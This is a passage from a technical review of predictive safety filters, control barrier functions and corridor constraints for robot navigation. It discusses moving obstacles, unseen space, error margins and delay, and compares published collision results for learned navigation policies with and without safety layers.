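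*Geometry-Aware Predictive Safety Filters on Humanoids* (Bena, Bahati and colleagues, 2025) includes the robot's heading in the plan. The system shrinks the free space by the robot's actual shape at each of a range of headings, producing a stack of maps. It uses these maps to compute a smooth safety function of position, heading and time that is positive where the whole robot fits. An MPC controller then plans forward, sideways and turning speeds that satisfy a control barrier function (CBF) condition at each step. The planning problem is nonlinear and non-convex. Sequential quadratic programming solved it 100 times a second, while updating the safety function took 20 to 100 milliseconds on a desktop computer with a graphics card.

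In the main test, a person steered a Unitree G1 humanoid for 100 seconds by moving a goal point without regard to safety. The robot was carrying a long object and was too wide in its usual orientation to fit between two obstacles. It turned and walked through the gap, then came back the same way. Bena and colleagues argue that a filter ignoring the robot's shape would have deadlocked at the gap, though they do not report running one.

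An overhead camera mapped the obstacles and motion capture located the robot, which made perception easy. The CBF condition applies only at the sampled times. According to one passage, the safety function was positive during the test, but according to another, it was positive for only most of the 100 seconds, so the robot may have briefly left the set that the filter treats as safe.

The system is a filter in the sense that its goal comes from outside and may be unsafe. But the MPC objective rewards approaching the goal, so the controller chooses the route and speed itself. The learned policy comes after the filter and turns the filter's velocity commands into leg movements. Because the system does not represent free space as a chain of convex regions, it avoids the assignment problem but has to solve a harder optimisation.

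### What corridor controllers follow

Most published corridor controllers follow a path from a conventional planner, which has already kept that path clear of known obstacles. Following such a path is easier than correcting a learned policy, so the published results may not carry over to learned policies.

Qu and colleagues' controller steers the robot towards waypoints from an A* search. It plans ten steps of 0.1 seconds each, and its objective pulls the robot towards the next two waypoints, with four times as much weight on the nearer one. This made the simulated robot's route shorter than it was with an earlier controller that used only one target at a time. All the tests ran in the Gazebo simulator, and the paper reports the size of the rectangles in detail but gives no collision rate.

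The controller also lacks two things a safety filter needs. Its motion model assumes the robot reaches each commanded speed instantly, so it reserves no braking distance. The permitted forward speed runs from 0.05 to 1 m/s, so a plan cannot end at rest. Qu and colleagues leave it to future work to find the conditions under which their problem always has a solution.

Mohammad and Bezzo also track a planned path. At each control cycle, their system casts rays up to 0.35 m long, spaced 1.6 cm apart, to both sides of the path and fits a smooth boundary curve through the free distances on each side. Each curve supplies a barrier function for the MPC. The barrier is the remaining clearance multiplied by a factor that shrinks when the robot drives faster or turns towards that side. The factor never reaches zero, so the barrier stays positive at any speed until contact. The barrier therefore makes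 the robot's motion more conservative but doesn't guarantee that the robot has room to stop.

A small network, trained by reinforcement learning, adjusts how quickly the value of each barrier function may decrease. This network is the only learned part of the system, and it does not choose where the robot goes.

Across 225 simulated runs in 45 cluttered worlds, the full system reached the goal 200 times, compared with 172 for the same controller without barrier constraints. This comparison does not separate the effect of the corridor from that of the learned adjustment. All 25 of the full system's failures happened on sharp turns, where the boundary curves crossed themselves, the MPC problem had no solution, and the robot collided. A stored braking plan might have prevented some of those collisions. The system also drove a real Jackal, a small four-wheeled robot, through an unfamiliar course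 without hitting anything.

Mohammad and Bezzo prove that, with this ray spacing, an obstacle can intrude between two rays by at most half a map cell, which is 2.5 cm here. They argue that shrinking the corridor by the robot's radius more than covers this intrusion. But the robot's body already takes up that radius, so a cautious design would shrink the corridor by another 2.5 cm.

The look-ahead corridor of Wei and colleagues merges the regions into one function, so steps don't have to be assigned to regions. For each region k, a smooth function Hₖ approximates the distance to the nearest side and is negative outside the region. The merged function is a weighted average of all the Hₖ, with most of the weight on the largest. An average cannot exceed its largest term, so wherever the merged function is positive, at least one Hₖ is positive and the point lies inside a region. A more standard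 formula subtracts a fixed safety allowance instead. With seven regions and the smoothing that Wei and colleagues use, that allowance would reduce clearance by up to 13 cm, which is a lot in a narrow doorway.

The controller follows a path from jump point search and uses feedback instead of MPC. The feedback grows near the corridor's boundary and pushes the robot back inside. The table shows the results in 25 simulated environments with static obstacles and 25 with moving ones.

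| Controller | Static: goals reached | Static: failures | Moving: goals reached | Moving: failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Path only | 10 | 15 collisions | 4 | 21 collisions |
| Boundary feedback without convex regions | 10 | 12 deadlocks, 3 timeouts | 23 | 1 deadlock, 1 timeout |
| One region around the robot | 21 | 4 timeouts | 23 | 1 collision, 1 timeout |
| Look-ahead corridor | 25 | none | 25 | none |

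Among static obstacles, all three versions with feedback avoided every collision. The look-ahead corridor had the advantage of keeping the robot moving through narrow passages and successive turns.

The safety proof assumes that the feedback keeps the robot away from the boundary, but the simulations do not establish this. The simulated robot could change its velocity almost instantly, so the simulations hardly tested braking. A real vehicle, about 0.6 m long and wide, completed five recorded runs at up to 0.5 m/s. Its controller checked whether the corners and edge midpoints of an enlarged rectangle around the vehicle were inside the corridor. Checking the corners alone would be enough in a single convex region, but a merged corridor can have inward corners, and a sharp one could enter the rectangle between two checked points.

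Replacing the planner in these systems with a learned policy is difficult. Mohammad and Bezzo explicitly assume that the path is smooth and free of obstacles, which rules out many of the paths that NoMaD produces. Wei and colleagues' method handles a bad path better because it cuts the path off at the first point without enough clearance.

*Integrating Flow Matching and Model Predictive Control for Safe Robot Navigation* (Holzmann, Pfefferkorn and colleagues, 2026) uses a generative network trained on human demonstrations to propose several paths. An MPC controller follows one that is clear of known obstacles and swerves around any new ones that the sensors detect. The plan has to rejoin the path by the end of the horizon, which may be impossible around a large obstacle, so the system solves the problem for several horizons in parallel and uses the shortest one that works. Holzmann and colleagues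 contrast this with a standard safety filter, because their MPC is the main controller and does not correct another controller's commands. The system also feeds the MPC solution back into the path generation, so the network isn't a black box. Holzmann and colleagues tested the system only in simulation.

Two of the systems filter an independent learned policy. *Predictive Safety Filter for Multi-Modal Learned Policies* solves a nonlinear problem over a horizon of one or two seconds. In one simulated scene, a wall blocks the way, and the unfiltered policy collides because it follows the right-hand manoeuvre it initially favours. One of the filters in the comparison optimises each proposed manoeuvre separately and picks the feasible one with the best predicted outcome. A corridor filter could do the same by building one corridor per manoeuvre, but it would need a separate optimisation for each.

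*Energy-Aware Path Following* (2026) describes a simpler filter for a learned driving policy that must keep the car within a corridor around its path. The filter simulates a range of steering rates a short way ahead and applies the admissible one closest to the policy's choice. In ordinary tests, it barely changed the average tracking error, which was 0.386 m with the filter and 0.387 m without it. When the car started up to 4.2 m from the path, the filter intervened often but did not prevent every departure from the corridor. There may have been no safe plan from some of those starting positions. The paper presents the filter as a practical aid without a formal guarantee.

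## Moving obstacles, unseen space and modelling error

People walk through offices, sensors cover only part of a room, and wheels slip. Each violates an assumption in a filter's safety proof. A filter can allow for them if the designer can bound each one, for example with a top speed for the people or a maximum slip per cycle. These allowances leave the robot less usable space and make it move more slowly, and the guarantee is weaker when obstacles move.

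### Obstacles that move

Suppose the disc drives at 1 m/s towards a cart instead of a wall. If the cart is stationary, the disc needs 0.6 m of clearance to keep its speed for another cycle, as it did with the wall. If the cart may approach at up to 0.5 m/s, it can cover 0.55 m in the 1.1 seconds before the disc comes to rest, so the required clearance rises to 1.15 m.

This ensures only that the disc has stopped before contact. The cart can still run into it, so standing still in free space no longer counts as a terminal safe set. The proof of recursive feasibility therefore fails at the last step of the plan. In the next cycle, the rest of the old plan is still clear because it already allowed for every place the cart could reach in that time. But the proof adds one more cycle of standing still, in which the cart can advance another 5 cm, and the old plan did not allow for that.

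A designer can require clearance only until the robot has stopped, and accept that a moving obstacle may hit it after that. The shifted plan then always satisfies the constraints, and the robot is never moving when a collision happens. Roboticists call this passive safety.

To avoid contact altogether, the disc would have to back away as fast as the cart approaches. Going from 1 m/s forwards to 0.5 m/s backwards takes 1.28 m of clearance, and the disc also needs free floor behind it for as long as the cart keeps coming. In *SANDO*, Kondo, Tordesillas and colleagues (2026) consider such a guarantee unrealistic in clutter, because it needs open space and a robot faster than every obstacle.

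Planning for a moving obstacle also requires a corridor that changes with time. Suppose the disc is driving at 1 m/s away from a cart 0.4 m behind it. If the filter enlarges the cart by 0.55 m for the whole plan, the disc starts inside the forbidden region and no plan exists. But the cart can move only 5 cm in the first cycle, so a time-varying corridor enlarges it by 5 cm for the first step, 10 cm for the second, and so on up to 55 cm for the eleventh. By then even a braking disc is 1 m from where the cart started, which is outside the 55 cm margin.

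SANDO, a trajectory planner for drones developed at MIT, builds such corridors. It divides the planned flight into short pieces and grows a separate set of convex regions for each piece, enlarging the obstacles by the furthest they could have moved by the end of that piece. An optimiser with integer variables then assigns each piece to a region. Kondo and colleagues prove that the whole resulting trajectory is collision-free if the obstacles respect the assumed limits on speed and size and position errors stay within a fixed buffer. They leave recursive feasibility open. When SANDO finds no new trajectory, the drone finishes the old one and hovers, and an obstacle may then reach it.

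The table shows how often SANDO reached its goal without a collision in a simulated area of 100 by 40 m, with ten flights per setting. SANDO received the obstacles' true current positions in the flights behind the first two result columns, and used only a simulated depth camera in those behind the last.

| Obstacles (moving) | Enlarged step by step | Enlarged fully at every step | Step by step, camera only |
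|---|---|---|---|
| 50 (about 33) | 100% | 90% | 80% |
| 100 (about 65) | 100% | 100% | 60% |
| 200 (about 130) | 100% | 30% | 40% |

In the densest scene, full enlargement left too little free space to plan in, even though the planner knew where every obstacle was. The losses in the last column came instead from limited sensing. The camera faced only forwards, and most collisions happened because the system detected an obstacle too late to avoid it.

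Assuming the worst about every obstacle rules out a lot of free space. *SPOT* (Srivastava, Chackenkulam and colleagues, 2026) instead assumes that each obstacle keeps its present velocity. For each stretch of a drone's path, lasting at most two seconds, its planner predicts the obstacles' positions every 0.2 seconds and grows a region that avoids all of them. Under this assumption, a cart crossing the disc's path blocks the floor ahead of the cart but not the floor behind it. The prediction fails if the cart changes velocity. If it stops, for example, it is 0.55 m from its predicted position after 1.1 seconds.

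SPOT also has a backup for deadlocks, when hovering would leave the drone exposed. SPOT picks a point away from the obstacles, inside a region clear of static ones, and the drone flies there before trying for the goal again. With 30 moving obstacles in a 16 m square, the drone succeeded in 80.2% of simulated runs with the backup and 52.2% without it. With 10 obstacles, the figures were 100% and 94.2%. Each figure supposedly comes from 50 runs, which can only give even whole percentages, so these are not plain success counts. The drone could fly at 1 m/s and no obstacle exceeded 0.5 m/s, which made retreat easier than it would be among people walking at a normal pace.

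The backup manoeuvre is useful, but SPOT's trajectories are still not safe by construction, because Srivastava and colleagues enforce speed limits and parts of the corridor through penalties and treat unexplored space as free.

### Space the sensors have not seen

Counting unseen floor as free breaks the safety proof because a fallback may end on floor the robot has never observed. Suppose the disc approaches a blind corner at 1 m/s and can see only 0.4 m of floor ahead. A filter that treats the floor beyond as free lets it continue. One cycle later, the disc sees a box just past the corner. It needs 0.5 m to stop but has only 0.3 m left, even though it passed every earlier check.

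If the filter counts unseen floor as occupied, the disc has to be able to stop within the floor it can see. For a visible distance s, its speed v must satisfy

0.1 v + v²/2 ≤ s

With 0.4 m visible, this limits the robot's speed to 0.8 m/s. The robot slows down at every corner. A planner that must keep its whole trajectory within known free space also makes the robot slower elsewhere, because each plan includes a braking phase.

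*FASTER* (Tordesillas, Lopez and colleagues, 2020) avoids much of this loss by planning two trajectories in each cycle. The first heads for the goal and may cross unseen space. The second branches off before the first leaves known free space, and comes to rest inside that space. The drone commits to the first trajectory up to the branching point and then to the second, which it flies only if the next round of planning fails. The planner tries to place the branching point at the last point on the first trajectory from which the drone could still stop before reaching unseen space.

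In a simulated turn around a corner, with the drone entering at 4.8 m/s, FASTER reached 6.02 m/s on the stretch the drone would actually fly, compared with 5.06 m/s when planning only in known space. A second test placed an obstacle just behind a corner and compared FASTER with a version that committed directly to the first trajectory, without a fallback. Both completed all five runs at a top speed of 4 m/s. The version without a fallback crashed in three of five runs at 6 m/s and in all five at 8 m/s, while FASTER completed every run. Testing a robot without a fallback only at low speed may therefore fail to reveal the risk of a crash.

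Tordesillas and colleagues also ran the planner on a wheeled robot, which reached about 2 m/s, roughly its top speed. Their safety proof assumes a static world and a map without errors.

A predictive filter around a learned policy already divides the work in much the same way. The policy can head for a doorway without having seen what is beyond it, because only the filter's plan has to end in known free space. The robot carries out the braking phase of that plan only when needed.

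Moving obstacles can also come out of unseen space, so SANDO enlarges the boundary of the unseen region just as it enlarges a moving obstacle. This can be very restrictive for the disc. If it passes an open doorway with 0.5 m between its edge and the unseen room, a person stepping out at 1.4 m/s could reach it in 0.36 seconds. To be at rest by then, after one more cycle at its present speed, the disc has to pass the doorway at no more than about 0.26 m/s.

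An obstacle can also be visible before the system recognises that it is moving. In one of SANDO's real flights, the tracker first reported a moving obstacle 1.2 seconds before the drone's closest approach to it. Once the planner enlarged the obstacle to allow for its motion, most of the free space disappeared, and 78% of planning attempts failed over the next 2.5 seconds, compared with 6.6% during the rest of the flight. The drone continued on its earlier trajectory and did not hit anything, but the proof did not cover this episode because that trajectory did not account for the obstacle's motion.

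### Margins for errors in motion and position

Constraint tightening turns a limit on the robot's errors into a margin along the corridor. Suppose the disc's estimated position is off by up to 4 cm, and slipping wheels add up to 1 cm of error in every cycle in which it moves. After i cycles of motion, the disc is within 4 + i centimetres of where the plan puts it. Each side of the corridor therefore moves inwards by that amount:

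a·p(i) ≤ b − 0.3 − m(i), where m(i) = 0.04 + 0.01 i

If the planned position satisfies this, the actual disc stays clear of the obstacle regardless of the direction of the errors. The margin stops growing once the plan brings the disc to rest, because a stationary disc does not slip.

The growing margin also keeps the next problem solvable. One cycle later, step i + 1 of the old plan becomes step i of the new one. The disc has slipped by up to 1 cm, which displaces the rest of the plan by the same amount. The old step had a margin of 4 + (i + 1) cm, so at least 4 + i cm remains, which is what the new step requires.

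This argument assumes the error in the position estimate stays the same between cycles. If it changes from 4 cm in one direction to 4 cm in the opposite direction, the whole plan appears to shift by 8 cm, and the filter may find no solution. The stored plan is still safe, because its margins cover the disc's true position.

In a long aisle 0.8 m wide, the disc's centre can move within a strip 20 cm wide, so a margin of 10 cm on each side closes the aisle. At 1 m/s the disc needs eleven cycles to stop, including the present one, and the margin grows to 15 cm, so the filter will not let it drive through at that speed. At 0.4 m/s it can stop within five cycles, and the margin grows to only 9 cm, which leaves a strip 2 cm wide. The disc can therefore get through only if it moves slowly and keeps its centre within 1 cm of the aisle's centre line.

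A tracking controller that steers the disc back towards its plan reduces the margin. If it removes a fifth of the deviation in each cycle, the deviation d obeys

d(i + 1) ≤ 0.8 d(i) + 1 cm

and never exceeds 5 cm, however long the plan. As long as the position estimate does not jump, the total margin stays below 9 cm and the aisle stays open even at full speed. But the controller needs some acceleration in reserve for its corrections. If the plan may use only 0.9 of the available 1 m/s², stopping from 1 m/s takes 0.56 m instead of 0.5 m.

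The state estimate can have a similar bound. Brunke, Zhou and Schoellig (2022), in *Robust Predictive Output-Feedback Safety Filter for Uncertain Nonlinear Control Systems*, combine a predictive filter with an estimator whose error measure e satisfies

e(k + 1) ≤ ρ e(k) + s

Here ρ is between 0 and 1 and describes how quickly old errors fade, while s is an upper limit on the effect of new noise and disturbances. The bound settles at s/(1 − ρ). Another version of the bound uses the latest measurement and grows when that measurement differs from the estimator's prediction. The filter provably keeps the system within its limits as long as the disturbances stay within theirs, but deliberately falsified measurements may exceed the disturbance limits. Brunke and colleagues tested the filter on a simulated mass with a spring and damper, a much simpler system than a robot with a camera.

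Choosing a realistic limit is difficult, as SANDO's hardware tests show. Kondo and colleagues allowed 0.3 m for the combined error in the obstacles' positions and the drone's tracking. In the four flights with motion capture as a reference, the error in an obstacle's position alone averaged 0.29 to 0.43 m. Over all twelve flights among moving obstacles, the drone was typically another 0.21 to 0.57 m from its commanded trajectory. No flight ended in a collision, but Kondo and colleagues acknowledge that the formal guarantee does not strictly hold on this drone. A buffer large enough to restore the guarantee would close many indoor routes. Even 0.3 m on each side would keep the disc out of any opening narrower than 1.2 m.

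A fixed margin wide enough for the worst conditions wastes space the rest of the time. Borquez and Fisac (2026) propose widening the margin when the learned policy's confidence is low. They tested this in simulations of F1TENTH cars, which are one-tenth-scale racing cars. In their slippery-tyre test, only the more cautious setting prevented every crash, which suggests that extra caution can make up for a wrong motion model, at least in this simulator.

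It is less certain that a policy's confidence falls when the robot needs more room. Pham and colleagues found that the scores of instruction-following agents predicted collisions poorly, and a policy may have no information about worn brakes or a wet floor. A sudden change of margin can also leave the filter without a solution. If the margin grows by 5 cm while the disc is in the aisle, no permitted position remains, and the filter has to fall back on the plan it stored under the narrower margin.

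I would set the safety margin to cover the known errors and use the policy's confidence only to widen it, so that an overconfident policy cannot remove that protection.

### Delay

Each command reaches the motors some time after the measurement it is based on. If camera, mapping and optimisation together take 0.2 seconds, the disc travels 0.2 m at full speed before it can react to anything new. This raises the clearance it needs in front of a stationary obstacle from 0.6 to 0.8 m. A cart approaching at 0.5 m/s also moves 0.1 m closer in that time, so the clearance needed for it rises from 1.15 to 1.45 m.

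The filter can at least avoid planning from a position the robot has already left. It can use the commands it has sent to predict where the robot will be when the new plan is ready, and start the plan there. FASTER starts each plan from a point further along the trajectory the drone is following. It sets the lead time to about 1.25 times the duration of the previous planning round. If planning takes longer than that, the drone discards the result and stays on its committed trajectory, which ends at rest in known free space.

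Following the old trajectory until a new one is ready handles slow computation well in a static world. With moving obstacles, the old trajectory becomes less reliable the longer the robot follows it. SANDO usually replanned within 18 to 36 milliseconds on its drone, but the longest run of failed attempts lasted 0.7 seconds. An obstacle moving at 0.5 m/s covers 0.35 m in that time. The old trajectory accounts for this motion only if the planner had information about the obstacle when it computed the path.

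### Returning after a violation

Sometimes an error exceeds its limit. Suppose the disc drifts towards a wall at 0.6 m/s. Its centre is at y = 0.2 m and would be at y = 0.5 m on contact, but a 9 cm margin requires the filter to keep it at or below y = 0.41 m. Full braking would stop it at y = 0.38 m. Then someone bumps into the disc and raises its speed to 0.7 m/s. Full braking would now stop it at y = 0.445 m, so the filter's problem has no solution, although the disc could still stop 5.5 cm short of the wall.

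The stored plan's commands remove only 0.6 m/s of sideways speed, so the disc would still be drifting at 0.1 m/s when they ran out. The filter therefore needs a new plan that starts from the measured state, even if that plan breaks a constraint.

Soft constraints let the filter return a plan even when every available plan violates a constraint. If the constraint is c(x) ≤ 0, the soft version is c(x) ≤ ξ, where the slack ξ ≥ 0 measures the violation. The filter first finds the smallest total slack that any plan needs. Among the plans that need no more than this, it then chooses the one whose command is closest to the policy's. When a plan without violations exists, the slack is zero and the filter behaves as it would with hard constraints. The limits on acceleration stay hard because the robot physically cannot exceed them.

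Softening alone does not ensure that the robot gets back within its limits. Wabersich and Zeilinger (2021), in *Predictive control barrier functions*, explain that the filter can shift its old plan forward by one step with the same total violation, so nothing forces the total to fall. They add two ingredients. The first is a tightening Δ(i) that grows with every step of the plan:

c(x(i)) ≤ −Δ(i) + ξ(i)

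When a planned state moves one step earlier in the plan at the next cycle, its constraint becomes slightly looser, and any slack it needed shrinks by up to Δ(i + 1) − Δ(i). The second component is a control barrier function for the end of the plan. This function is zero or negative inside the terminal safe set, and from any nearby state outside the set, some permitted command reduces it.

With a large enough weight on the violation at the end of the plan, the smallest total violation is a control barrier function. It falls each cycle until it reaches zero, and the ordinary filter can then resume. The extra optimisation depends only on the current state, so it can run while the policy is computing its command.

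The proof covers recovery only from states whose total violation is below a threshold, and it assumes that the motion model is exact from then on. The robot approaches the safe set asymptotically, with no deadline for reaching it. Most importantly, the filter no longer guarantees that the robot avoids a collision in the meantime. If the bump had raised the disc's speed to 0.8 m/s, full braking would have stopped it only at y = 0.52, beyond the point of contact. Soft constraints are therefore most useful when the limit includes a margin, because the robot can then break the limit without touching anything.

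## Measured effects on collisions and progress

Several groups have added a safety layer to a navigation policy and counted collisions with and without it. Some of these layers bend the policy's path away from obstacles, and others use control barrier functions (CBFs). The results show how much a separate layer can help an existing policy, but they are only indirect evidence about corridor-constrained predictive filters, because most of the layers tested work differently.

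### Bending the policy's path

SaferPath, which stretches or shrinks a learned path until it is clear of obstacles, has the most complete before-and-after figures. Zhang and colleagues ran GNM, ViNT and NoMaD in simulation with and without SaferPath, 50 times per setting. The robot had only a colour camera. In the first two scenes, the guidance for the policies predated the obstacles.

| Scene | Policy | Success, policy alone | Success with SaferPath | Collisions per run, policy alone | Collisions per run with SaferPath |
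|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacles along the walls | GNM | 68% | 82% | 0.70 | 0.08 |
| | ViNT | 94% | 94% | 0.22 | 0 |
| | NoMaD | 56% | 98% | 1.46 | 0.02 |
| Further obstacles in mid-corridor | GNM | 26% | 74% | 1.22 | 0.06 |
| | ViNT | 80% | 94% | 0.80 | 0.08 |
| | NoMaD | 20% | 94% | 2.34 | 0.06 |
| Dense obstacle field, no goal | NoMaD | 38% | 96% | 2.66 | 0.04 |
| Narrow corridors | GNM | 0% | 76% | 4.36 | 0.42 |
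| | ViNT | 0% | 80% | 4.04 | 0.16 |
| | NoMaD | 0% | 54% | 4.10 | 0.52 |

A run counts as a success if the robot arrives in time, however often it collides. This is why ViNT's success rate in the first scene is 94% with or without SaferPath, although adding SaferPath reduced its collisions from 11 to zero.

In the narrow corridors, part of the improvement comes from the emergency stop that SaferPath makes when no rescaled path is clear. Zhang and colleagues also tested ViNT without this stop, so that the robot followed the policy's original path instead. Success fell from 80% to 70%, and collisions rose from 0.16 to 1.14 per run. The stop therefore accounts for about a quarter of the full system's reduction from 4.04 collisions per run.

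Another variant moved all the constraints into the path-tracking MPC and solved the problem with IPOPT, a general-purpose solver. The robot never reached the goal and collided 2.28 times per run. Zhang and colleagues argue that the map derived from the image is too irregular for conventional solvers to handle in real time. They did not try a corridor of convex regions, which would give the solver an easier problem.

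The full system averaged 0.16 collisions per run, or eight collisions in 50 runs. This low rate neither confirms nor refutes the guarantee of a formal filter, because SaferPath does not meet the conditions of the proof. Its depth network estimates relative depth between 0 and 1 instead of distances in metres, the camera misses obstacles to the side, and the planned path is not required to leave room to stop. Zhang and colleagues also ran the system on a four-legged Unitree Go2, but they give no collision counts for those runs, and they do not report computing time.

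Kim, Sim and colleagues (2025) tested a simpler correction, *CARE*, on real robots. CARE estimates distances in metres from the policy's own camera image. It models each nearby obstacle point as a repulsive force, weighting close points far more than distant ones, and finds the waypoint where the total force is strongest. It then rotates the whole path according to the direction of that force, up to a fixed limit. If this requires a sharp turn, the robot turns on the spot first. CARE has no formal guarantee because it does not check whether the rotated path is clear.

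The main test was a 24 m corridor with 15 boxes that the policies' goal pictures did not show. Each combination of robot, policy and layer drove through ten box layouts at up to 0.2 m/s. Arrivals include runs with collisions. In the table, the number before each arrow is for the policy alone, and the number after it is for the policy with CARE.

| Robot (camera's field of view) | Policy | Collisions per run | Arrivals | Mean time |
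|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoCoBot (170°) | NoMaD | 0.7 → 0 | 50% → 90% | 133 → 136 s |
| | ViNT | 0.4 → 0 | 50% → 80% | 130 → 135 s |
| TurtleBot4 (89.5°) | NoMaD | 0.7 → 0.3 | 20% → 50% | 127 → 149 s |
| | ViNT | 0.2 → 0.1 | 70% → 100% | 134 → 146 s |
| RoboMaster (120°) | NoMaD | 0.8 → 0.1 | 30% → 80% | 126 → 147 s |
| | ViNT | 1.0 → 0.2 | 50% → 80% | 126 → 156 s |

With ten runs per cell, the change for ViNT on the TurtleBot4 is a single collision. The overall pattern is more convincing and depends on the camera. The LoCoBot's fisheye lens keeps obstacles in view during a turn. The RoboMaster's camera sits at the front and passes an obstacle before the body does, so the side of the robot can still hit it. Kim and colleagues also attribute collisions to errors in estimated depth, especially on plain surfaces and in difficult lighting.

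The ordering was the same in a test of free exploration among ten boxes in an area of 3.5 by 2.8 m, with 20 runs per setting. NoMaD alone drove 1.4 to 2.9 m on average before its first collision. With CARE, it drove 21.7 m on the LoCoBot, 8.5 m on the RoboMaster and 4.6 m on the TurtleBot4. The LoCoBot figure is probably too low, because the researchers stopped each run at 30 m.

In another test, people stepped into the LoCoBot's way from the side, from behind or from the front. The robot hit them in 55 of 60 runs when it used NoMaD or ViNT alone, and in none of 60 when CARE was added. This is a striking result for such a simple method, but the robot was moving at 0.2 m/s and could stop almost at once.

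### A filter that uses only camera images

CARE and SaferPath both build a map from the camera image. In *Distilling Privileged Control Barrier Functions into RGB-Only Safety Filters*, Yoo, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained a network that filters commands without building a map. It takes three recent images, the robot's speed and the proposed command, and outputs a corrected command in 9.2 milliseconds on the robot's own computer.

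The network learned by imitating a CBF filter in a photorealistic simulation of each test site. The filter had access to the true positions of the robot, the walls and a walking person. So that the network could learn the filter's decisions from images, the filter accounted for the person only if they had been in the camera's view in at least one of the three frames, and it estimated their velocity from that view.

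The researchers tested the network with three policies at three sites. One policy was trained by imitation, one by reinforcement learning, and the third was the public version of ViNT. Each row of simulated results averages 900 runs, and each row of real results averages 90. A run ended at the first collision.

| Setting | Reached goal | Hit a static obstacle | Hit a person | Ran out of time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
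| Simulation, no filter | 48.9% | 25.4% | 21.6% | 4.1% |
| Simulation, teacher | 76.8% | 1.2% | 7.3% | 14.7% |
| Simulation, camera-only filter | 74.0% | 3.1% | 10.8% | 12.1% |
| Real robot, no filter | 41% | 24% | 32% | 2% |
| Real robot, camera-only filter | 69% | 10% | 11% | 10% |

On the real robot, collisions fell from 51 to 19 in 90 runs. For ViNT, they fell from 19 to 7 in 30 runs. The student's results are close to the teacher's, so most of the teacher's behavior seems learnable from images.

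The camera-only filter has no formal guarantee, because nothing forces the network's output to satisfy the CBF condition. The teacher solves for a command that satisfies the condition, but it still collided in 8.5% of runs, probably in part because its constraints leave out people who approach from outside the camera's view. Yoo and colleagues add a margin for errors in the person's estimated velocity, but they state that this margin is not a probabilistic guarantee.

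The test favoured the filter because the filter had been trained in simulated copies of the same three sites, on data from the same three policies. The results therefore do not show how it would work in a new building. Combining data from all three policies worked slightly better than training a separate filter for each, which suggests that the filter does not depend on the behaviour of one policy. However, nobody measured its collision rate with a policy that had contributed no data.

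### Barrier filters with measured distances

In *Caging Vision-Language Navigation for Legged Robots via Barrier-Certified Safety Architecture*, Kulkarni, Katragadda and colleagues (2026) use a laser scanner to supervise large models that turn spoken-style instructions into moves such as "turn left 30 degrees" or "forward 50 cm". With the scanner, the system doesn't have to guess distances from images. The safety layer converts each move into a nearby goal position, samples possible motions over the next 2.5 seconds, and carries out the best one that passes a barrier check. If none passes, the robot follows a backup command.

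The check lets the clearance around every part of the robot shrink by at most 5% per 0.05-second step. This limits the speed of approach, in metres per second, to roughly the clearance in metres, as the simple clearance barrier does with α = 1 per second.

Kulkarni and colleagues prove that the clearance never becomes negative, under conditions that are hard to meet. The robot must follow velocity commands exactly, the map and the model of the robot's body must be correct, and a valid backup must exist from every safe state. The proof uses zero velocity as the backup, which works only because the motion model lets the robot stop instantly. The analysis also leaves out delays, position errors and moving obstacles.

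A walking robot cannot stop instantly, but the speed limit leaves it some distance to stop. The example disc needs 0.5 m to stop from 1 m/s, and the rule allows that speed only with about 1 m of clearance. This margin may help explain why the Unitree G1 humanoid did not collide in any of its 175 test runs with the barrier check. If those runs were all comparable, the true collision rate would be below about 1.7% with 95% confidence.

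With 15 long instructions given to each of four models, the G1 collided in all 60 runs without the layer and in none of the 60 runs with it. This is the most dramatic result in the paper but the least informative about the barrier, because the runs without the layer also lacked the motion planner and the route planner. The difference therefore reflects the combined effect of all three.

Other tests give a much better idea of what the barrier contributes, because they kept the planner and switched off only the barrier check. In 75 runs per setting, adding the check cut the collision rate from 33% to zero on simple instructions and from 50% to zero on complex ones, while the completion rate stayed at 75%. When the researchers suddenly put an obstacle in the robot's way, it collided in all 20 runs without the check and in none with it, even though both versions could replan the route.

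On the four-legged Vision 60, the barrier reduced collisions from 67% to 20% on simple instructions and from 91% to 8% on complex ones. The remaining collisions mostly involved obstacles missing from the map, such as thin wires, table edges, narrow poles and objects in the older scanner's blind spots.

*Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* compares a barrier filter with a terminal constraint that restricts where each MPC plan may end. Both the barrier and the constraint come from networks trained on numerical solutions that identify the states from which the robot can still avoid a collision. The underlying controllers are not learned. The test robot drives at a constant 1 m/s and can avoid obstacles only by steering.

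On real hardware, an MPC planner that considered only distances to obstacles completed two of ten obstacle layouts. With the learned terminal constraint, MPC completed seven. Adding the barrier filter to the unmodified original planner raised its count to ten. The improvement from two to ten is unlikely to be due to chance. The difference between seven and ten is weaker evidence, because if the two methods were equally good, all three failures would still occur with the terminal constraint about one time in ten.

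Simulations with 100 runs per setting support the same ordering. The filter did better than the terminal constraint at horizons of 0.5, 1 and 2 seconds, and about as well at 3 seconds. This may be because the filter checks the measured state 200 times a second, whereas the planner constrains a predicted state 20 times a second. Predictive safety filters also rely on a terminal constraint, so this is a reason to run them fast or follow them with a fast CBF stage.

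The filter can also supply all the obstacle avoidance. In another simulation, a basic controller flew a quadrotor straight at its goal without any information about obstacles. With the learned barrier, the quadrotor succeeded in 91.5% of 200 scenarios, and in 90.5% when the obstacles had sizes absent from the training data. With a hand-tuned barrier, the success rates were 58.5% and 45%, respectively.

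The network's structure guarantees that it never classifies a mapped obstacle as safe, but not that the robot always has a steering command that satisfies the barrier condition. Nobody verified that such a command always exists for the trained network, and the filter may relax the condition when no command meets it. In one hardware run, the robot briefly left the set that the filter treats as safe but did not hit anything. An added margin around the obstacles provided some physical room.

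Hajizadeh, Pourrafi Arabani and colleagues (2026) put barrier conditions inside the model predictive controller in *OASIS*. A learned policy chooses a subgoal up to 1.35 m away, and the controller drives towards it among static and moving obstacles. They tested the system only in simulation, with noisy obstacle measurements and 100 runs in each of five scenes.

| Guidance | Barrier conditions | Success | Collisions | Timeouts | Mean controller time |
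|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned subgoals | No | 68.8% | 30.8% | 0.4% | 4.7 ms |
| Learned subgoals | Yes | 77.4% | 19.2% | 3.4% | 36.3 ms |
| Final goal only | No | 59.2% | 40.8% | 0% | 5.5 ms |
| Final goal only | Yes | 68.4% | 31.2% | 0.4% | 38.4 ms |

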